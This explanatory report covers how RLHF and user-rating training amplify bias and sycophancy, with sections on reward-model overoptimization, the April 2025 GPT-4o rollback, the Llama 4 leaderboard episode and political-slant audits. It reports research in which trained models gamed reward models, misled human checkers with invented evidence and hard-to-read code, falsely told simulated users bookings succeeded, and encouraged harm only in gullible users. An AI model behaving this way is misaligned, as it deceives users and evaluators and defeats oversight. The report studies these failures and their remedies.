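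The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and that training reaches the ideal solution, but real training runs stop short of that solution. Careless raters also weaken the effect. If half the labels are random, the split becomes 52.5 to 47.5, and with β at 0.1 the slanted share falls from 88% to 73%. The result also depends on the starting model. With the original split, a model that starts by giving the slanted answer 10% of the time ends at about 45%.

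A slant that makes answers worse is less dangerous. Suppose the slanted answer is less clear, and the other answer would win 60% of the votes on clarity alone. The model then gives the slanted answer only 11% of the time. However, a capable model can usually write an answer that is both clear and slanted, and when the answers are equally clear, it still gives the slanted one 88% of the time.

An opinion that most raters share can also stay rare after training if the starting model rarely expresses it. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer that answer, training with β at 1 raises its share only to 1.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls extreme cases, in which a minority's opinion disappears from the model's answers altogether, "preference collapse", and reports finding it in experiments with two small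 models.

Amplification is sometimes useful. If 60% of raters pick the correct date of a battle, users want the model to give that date every time, not 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about random errors, which a low β removes much as a majority vote would. But the developer generally uses one β for everything, so a β low enough to correct mistakes about dates also removes the minority view in a political disagreement.

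### Rewarding the wrong trait

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the reward model may score answers higher for any trait that tends to accompany quality. *Alignment Tampering*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that when a model's biased answers are also its better ones, raters choose them for their quality and training amplifies the bias.

Length and formatting are well-documented cases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial chatbots with the majority verdict of three people on each pair. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five traits tested, their choices differed from the human majority's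 on 39.4% of pairs. People chose lists almost as often as the reward models did, but the reward models chose jargon and vague claims far more often.

The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind the four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time, very close to the lean in the rent control example. If a reward model adds even a tiny bonus for jargon, it scores the answer with jargon higher in every pair that is otherwise equal. A reward model can therefore exaggerate the preference for a trait before reinforcement learning begins.

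A confident tone can have the same effect, because raters may take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. Once a reward model has learned to score confident answers higher, the language model can raise its score by sounding more confident, even if its answers are no more accurate.

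Political framing could spread in this way even if no rater had a political preference. Suppose raters ignore political wording and choose the clearer answer 80% of the time. If answers that use one party's vocabulary are clearer in 60% of pairs, they win 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A reward model that measured clarity perfectly would not reward the vocabulary itself. But particular words are easier to detect than clarity, and a reward model that attributed the wins entirely to those words would push the share of answers using them to 92% with β at 0.1. The correlation might arise because the starting model was trained on more well-edited text from one side, in which case an audit of the raters and their instructions would find nothing wrong.

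Developers can test whether political wording affects an answer's score by changing only that wording and scoring the answer again. This is harder than testing the effect of jargon, because people may disagree about whether "tax relief" and "tax cut" differ only in wording.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward models are also inaccurate, and a language model trained against one will find answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to stand in for the human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled, and optimised a language model's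 answers against the smaller models' scores.

At first, the score from the large model rose along with the score from the small one. Then the large model's score began to fall while the small one's kept rising. The researchers found this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n, they fitted the formula

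true improvement = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The improvement is greatest at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

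Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely move the model for a given amount of preference data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Leaving out constants, they found that the best achievable improvement grows as

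√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The developer should therefore raise K only in line with the logarithm of M. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable improvement by about 11%, so buying more labels soon becomes an expensive way to make optimisation safer.

Both experiments treat the large reward model as the truth. They measure how far a trained model departs from what that model rewards, so they can't detect when the large model is wrong. If 55% of real raters favour landlords, a reward model that fits their ratings perfectly will favour landlords too, and a graph like Gao and colleagues' would show only improvement.

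### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, shows what happens when raters share a bias. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but researchers had already looked for its origins in paid raters' data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer.

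No feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. In a separate test with 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

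Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to praise texts the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made a related model less likely to repeat such mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the raters' comparisons can't be the only cause.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a likely explanation for these mixed results. They prove that gentle optimisation increases sycophancy when answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Otherwise, it reduces sycophancy or leaves it unchanged. They also generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher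 average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

A majority of votes for agreeing answers isn't enough to make training sycophantic. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% in the tenth, perhaps because the claim is dangerous. They win 54% of the votes overall, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of the other answers, because losing 99% of the votes changes the score far more than winning 60%. Strong optimisation can still favour agreement if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores. And if the starting model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, training has little to amplify.

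Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) put less blame on raters in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the newest study of the labels themselves, which was done at Meta. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded answers to more than 40,000 prompts containing a claim, from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

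The preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues call weak is still strong enough to do harm. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55% in the rent control example. The researchers didn't train a reward model on these labels, so they don't know whether one would learn to reward agreement only when the user is right, but they warn that it might learn a broader link between agreement and reward. On invalid moral claims, the preference for the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Paid raters therefore don't inevitably reward flattery, and a developer can reduce how much they do by changing whom it asks and how.

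Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake in it. They present this as a conjecture and don't test it.

### Convincing wrong answers

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks and asked people to check the results. In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice between two options. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

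| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models' answers became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward model, readers' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so laziness doesn't explain these errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that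 were harder to read but passed the checkers' tests.

Arguments that persuaded raters scored well, so training made them more common, even though no one had told the models to deceive anybody. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

The models were weak by today's standards and the time limits were strict, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues' later results suggest that automated judges have a related weakness. On questions about scientific research, their models often favoured vague answers where people favoured specific ones. Vague claims are harder to prove wrong, so a model that learns to make them will look more accurate than it is.

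### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 means the model gives the slanted answer about rent control 60% of the time instead of 88%. But it also gives a correct answer that 80% of raters prefer only 94% of the time, instead of almost always. A stronger penalty also keeps the model closer to whatever slant it had at the start. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

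Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two settings, one for how closely the model follows its starting point and one for how varied its answers are. In the rent control example, keeping the first at 0.1 and raising the second to 0.2 cuts the share of slanted answers from 88% to 73%. Raising the second to 1 would make the model match the raters' 55 to 45 split. In practice, intermediate settings gave the best results, because answers got worse as they became more varied.

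Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, so that the language model can't get a high reward by exploiting one reward model's quirks. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. These methods don't help with a bias that all the reward models have learned from the same raters. A developer could train each reward model on ratings from a different group, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each group.

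A more direct method is to correct for a known trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with the exaggerated trait always lost. This cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and halved the average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version, without lowering the models' general test results. Correcting for length alone is less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that it didn't stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse, perhaps because the model exploited other traits instead.

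Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction for agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. To apply it, the developer needs to detect agreement reliably and know which of the user's beliefs are false. A similar deduction for political slant would need a measure of slant that both sides accept. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest adjusting the data instead. They would sort comparisons by whether the user was right and give more weight to those that teach the model to correct mistakes.

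AI critics can point out possible errors in an answer to raters. This could help with wrong answers like the ones in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which people had only minutes to check. But they say that most studies of such help haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic can also persuade raters of something false, and it may add its own bias on political questions.

Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't reliably reduce flattery. The commercial chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers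 then trained a small model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 that favoured the opposite values. Models trained on the first set wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second, a small difference that grew throughout training. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to increase sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

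Rewards based on automatic checks avoid the raters' biases, as Wen and colleagues' experiment with true correctness shows, but they work only if the checks are thorough. Their automatic reward for programming ran only the two simplest tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. A developer can automatically check the dates, figures and quotations in a political answer, but not whether an answer about rent control should begin with tenants who can't afford to move or with landlords who stop building.

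## Using ratings from users: what a developer gains by pleasing them

People who use a finished chatbot also judge its answers. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two answers shown side by side, or stop using the product. Developers can train on these reactions much as they train on paid raters' comparisons. A paid rater earns the same whether or not an answer is flattering, but a user may enjoy the flattery, and the company earns money when that user comes back.

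### What a thumbs-up measures

Users' ratings cost a developer almost nothing, arrive every day and are about questions people really ask. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the ratings can help a developer tailor answers to each user, and that satisfied users tend to use the product more. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't suit most of these ratings, because users give a thumbs-up to a single answer instead of choosing between two. Developers can instead use methods such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model directly on answers labelled good or bad.

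A thumbs-up shows that a user was satisfied when they read the answer. That is often a sign that the answer was good, especially if the user asked for code and has just run it. But a user who asks whether to lend a friend money rates the advice today and may not learn for a year whether it was good. Users also can't always see what a chatbot has done for them, such as whether a booking went through. Some mainly want to hear that they are right, and a few may rate dishonestly to change the model.

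Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. Suppose half of all users like an answer and half dislike it, but 3% of those who like it rate it and only 1% of those who dislike it do. The developer then sees 75% approval, and collecting more ratings in the same way won't correct the figure.

### The commercial incentive

A company that sells subscriptions loses income when a user leaves for a rival whose AI is more agreeable. If the company's AI tells a customer that their business plan is bad, the customer may be annoyed, and the company earns nothing from the money they save by dropping the plan. Developers also gain publicity from a high place on a public leaderboard, and the best-known one ranks models by anonymous users' votes for the answers they prefer.

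Whether a company gains from keeping people talking depends on how it makes money. When users pay a flat monthly fee, each extra conversation adds to the company's computing costs but not its revenue, so it gains from renewals rather than long sessions. A company that earns money from advertising in its chatbot does gain from long sessions. Business customers who lose money on wrong answers give companies a reason to value accuracy, but people asking for personal advice seldom have such a clear way to discover a mistake.

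### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

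OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned mainly about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. The company released the update because users had responded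 well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably pass the test.

OpenAI knows what it changed, which tests it ran and why it went ahead, but it is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes together may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to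 measure how much that signal contributed. The earlier account also describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, so their use alone can't explain why this update went wrong when others hadn't.

Giving users' ratings more weight in training could explain why a model becomes more flattering. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.5 lower on users' ratings, and the developer trains on a weighted average of the two. If both answers start out equally common and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the ideal trained model flatters 10% of the time when users' ratings have a tenth of the weight, 35% when they have three-tenths, and 73% when they have half. The developer might reach the higher weight through several adjustments that each look harmless.

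Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in April that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. The two accounts came too early to include any results.

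### Training a model to please simulated users

Williams and colleagues had already isolated the effect of users' approval in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. The simulated users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about trying something harmful, or asked political questions. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

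Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or attack someone. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. On political questions it came to agree with the user's view, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. The researchers considered this unanimity unrealistic for therapy, so they ran versions in which only some users rewarded them. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. The result didn't depend on the descriptions mentioning gullibility.

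An example shows why the honest majority didn't prevent this. Suppose each of 100 users gives a score of 1 for an answer they like and −1 for one they dislike, and two of them want harmful encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone scores 96, and one that encourages everyone scores −96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each the answer it likes scores 100. Training therefore favours telling them apart, and the developer sees only a rise in approval from 98% to 100%. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't target individual raters this way.

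The researchers had only partial success in preventing the behaviour. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original.

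Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but their experiments involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons. The 2% figure is their assumption, and nobody knows how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something dangerous.

### How flattery affects the people who rate it

Experiments with real people have tested milder flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a dispute, choosing only posts whose writer the readers had blamed. In 51% of these cases, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

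The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. People who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a 7-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and reported being 13% more likely to use it again. Both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, so users apparently didn't recognise the flattery as a fault. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, cites later research that also found that users were unlikely to notice it.

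However, the experiment compares flattery with condemnation, because the researchers instructed the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A neutral adviser might have produced smaller gaps, since some of the difference may come from people resenting the criticism. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Science* later published the study, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

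Cheng and Lee also worked on a larger project that did include a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family.

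But they were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. They didn't spend measurably less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and self-reported, but a developer who asked users only about the chatbot would have missed it.

In another of the project's experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

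Users don't reward every kind of agreement, though. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. A developer may therefore be able to keep some of the warmth users like while training the model to question their assumptions.

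### Winning votes on a leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), converts the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. On its scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Voters usually can't check a long answer thoroughly, so style can decide many close contests.

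Meta took advantage of this when it entered Llama 4 in April 2025. An experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers.

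In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. But Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, cited the experimental version's score of 1417 in the same sentence as the released model's value for money. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, according to AiNews. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't show how many votes emojis and formatting won.

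Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish the best version's score and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. To test how much luck could help, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

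Arena replied that any company could test as many versions as it had capacity for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It said the gap between the identical copies was within the expected statistical error. It also said the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points depended on arbitrary assumptions. The paper is inconsistent here, since it also gives a gain of 50 points from twice as many versions. Arena calculated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes arrived.

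Arena is right that the copies' scores don't differ significantly, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this kind of random error. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of about 21 points, like those copies, the luckiest would on average score about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of the votes, but it can move a model up several places. When a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promises to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. This is a sensible remedy, because new votes would remove the advantage.

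A model that really suits voters' tastes keeps its advantage when new votes come in. Choosing the most popular of 27 versions is a form of training on users' ratings, even if no rating enters a reward model. Arena argues that this helps companies find their best models, which is true only if voters prefer the better answers. Singh and colleagues also found that adding data from the leaderboard to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is made from similar questions, and the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

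Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, the leaderboard lists only generally available models. This makes it harder for a company to advertise one model with another's score, but the company can still give its public model the style that wins votes.

### What users add to a paid pool

The best argument for users' ratings is that paid raters are a narrow group. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors, while 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by April 2025. Those users include nurses, farmers and speakers of languages that a vendor may not cover. They also know what they meant by a question, whereas a paid rater has to guess. And they aren't trying to match a vendor's answer key.

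This makes users good judges of whether an answer was clear, relevant and suited to their circumstances, but not of claims they can't check. The users who leave ratings also may not resemble those who don't. A developer can get some of the same breadth by paying raters. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, paid raters from five countries favoured agreeable answers much less than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Ratings from users are therefore most useful for finding problems that paid raters have missed. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can ask experts to find out what before changing the model.

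### Checks before and after release

Developers can wait before asking whether an answer helped. They have to ask about more than the chatbot, since Ibrahim and colleagues' participants still found the sycophantic one more helpful after weeks of use. A developer might ask whether the code still works, or whether the user has made up with the friend they were arguing with. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction, the developer would need about 400 people in each group, which is very few for a large company. A three-week trial also seems short enough to fit between updates, given that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But such surveys raise privacy problems, and many users won't reply.

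Tests for sycophancy can block a release if the developer sets the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, managers can overrule a bad result because users like the product, just as OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts. A simple test is to ask the same question on behalf of people with opposite opinions and check whether the facts in the answer change. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also vary the user's personality and inspect conversations like those used in training, because a model may behave badly only with people who seem easy to influence.

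Limiting the weight of thumbs data helps when another reward signal scores the honest answer higher. In the earlier example, a weight of one-tenth kept flattery to 10% of answers. But if the other signals score both answers equally, as they might for advice about a quarrel, the model flatters the user in 62% of answers at the same weight. The developer has to lower the weight further for personal advice, or pay people to judge those answers.

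## Measuring a model's political slant

People who can't see the rating instructions or the comparisons can still test the finished model by asking it political questions. An auditor has to decide whether the model may answer freely, who judges the answers, and what counts as neutral. These choices affect the result so much that one test found xAI's chatbot to be the furthest left of the leading models, while another found that it leaned right.

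### Forced choices

The simplest method is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. The model agrees or disagrees with each statement, and the auditor uses its answers to place it on a political map. For Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers told ChatGPT to reply only "Support" or "Not support". The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Danish researchers had several models take positions on statements from candidate tests, the quizzes that match voters with politicians. Motoki et al. (2023) compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with its answers when told to impersonate a party's supporters, and found that it leaned towards the Democrats in the US, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain.

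Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, and they show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but users seldom make it choose. Suppose a model that can answer freely presents both sides on nine questions out of ten and takes the left's side on the tenth. If it also leans very slightly left on the other nine, a test that forces it to choose will record ten left-wing answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates declining to answer from expressing a bias, and finds that models often avoid ideological questions.

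Forced answers also depend on the wording. Some models tend to agree with whatever they read, so the Brookings researchers put each statement in two forms. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes, then reversed the questions, added arguments or translated them. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues, but Mistral-7B changed on 19. A single score for Mistral would mostly reflect how the auditor phrased the questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* acknowledges that quizzes also miss how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation.

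### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models by having them answer in their own words instead. It asked more than two dozen questions designed by researchers, limited each answer to 30 words and turned personalisation off. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give the results.

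| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya's position in the table is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as built on conservative principles. The gap between Claude and Grok in the first column means little because it is only one answer out of about 30.

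The ranking would change if we subtracted the right-leaning share of answers from the left-leaning share, and Grok and Gemini would tie at 7 points. But almost three-quarters of Grok's answers took one side, and the left- and right-leaning ones happened to nearly cancel out, while very few of Gemini's answers took a side. Someone who asks Grok about a single topic may well get a one-sided answer. On trans rights, for example, it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Elon Musk's.

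The coding is also rather coarse. An answer that mentions both sides and then recommends the left's policy counts as "both". Someone also has to decide which position belongs to the right. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which raised its balance score, although most conservatives would probably not consider that their position.

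### What the 30-word limit did

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tested how much of the result came from the Post's instructions by repeating the test on two of the models and removing the restrictions one after another. The last step dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

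| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| The same conditions, repeated | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit accounts for about 18 points of GPT-5.5's score and 21 of Claude's. A 30-word answer has room for one argument with a reason, or two arguments without reasons. The other instructions affected GPT-5.5's score even more than the word limit did. They asked for writing at a 9th-grade level and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The source's author suspects that the words "the essay" led the model to write a persuasive essay, but the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

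The 30-word limit doesn't explain the differences between models, because Gemini gave both sides within it. Some people ask for one-sentence replies, so short answers aren't entirely artificial. The Post's test is best read as showing which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, and the version without instructions as showing how it answers a plain question.

Even then, the measured size of the slant depends on how the auditor codes the answers. The same author rescored the answers to the non-fringe questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as judges. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 15.8% of its answers, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left and 10.5% were rated solidly left, and a newspaper could honestly report any of these figures. For Claude, 29.5% of answers showed some preference for the left.

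The AI judges came from the same companies as the models they scored. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's reporter on 178 of 180 labels, which suggests that the simple coding is reliable. Only the author checked the stricter coding, by reading a sample.

### Swapping the political side

An auditor can also send a model pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a speech for a Republican senator who wants less immigration and one for a Democratic senator who wants more. If the first speech is short and full of warnings and the second is eloquent, the model has a double standard, even if it never states an opinion. This test is relevant to the many users who want help with a task rather than the model's opinion.

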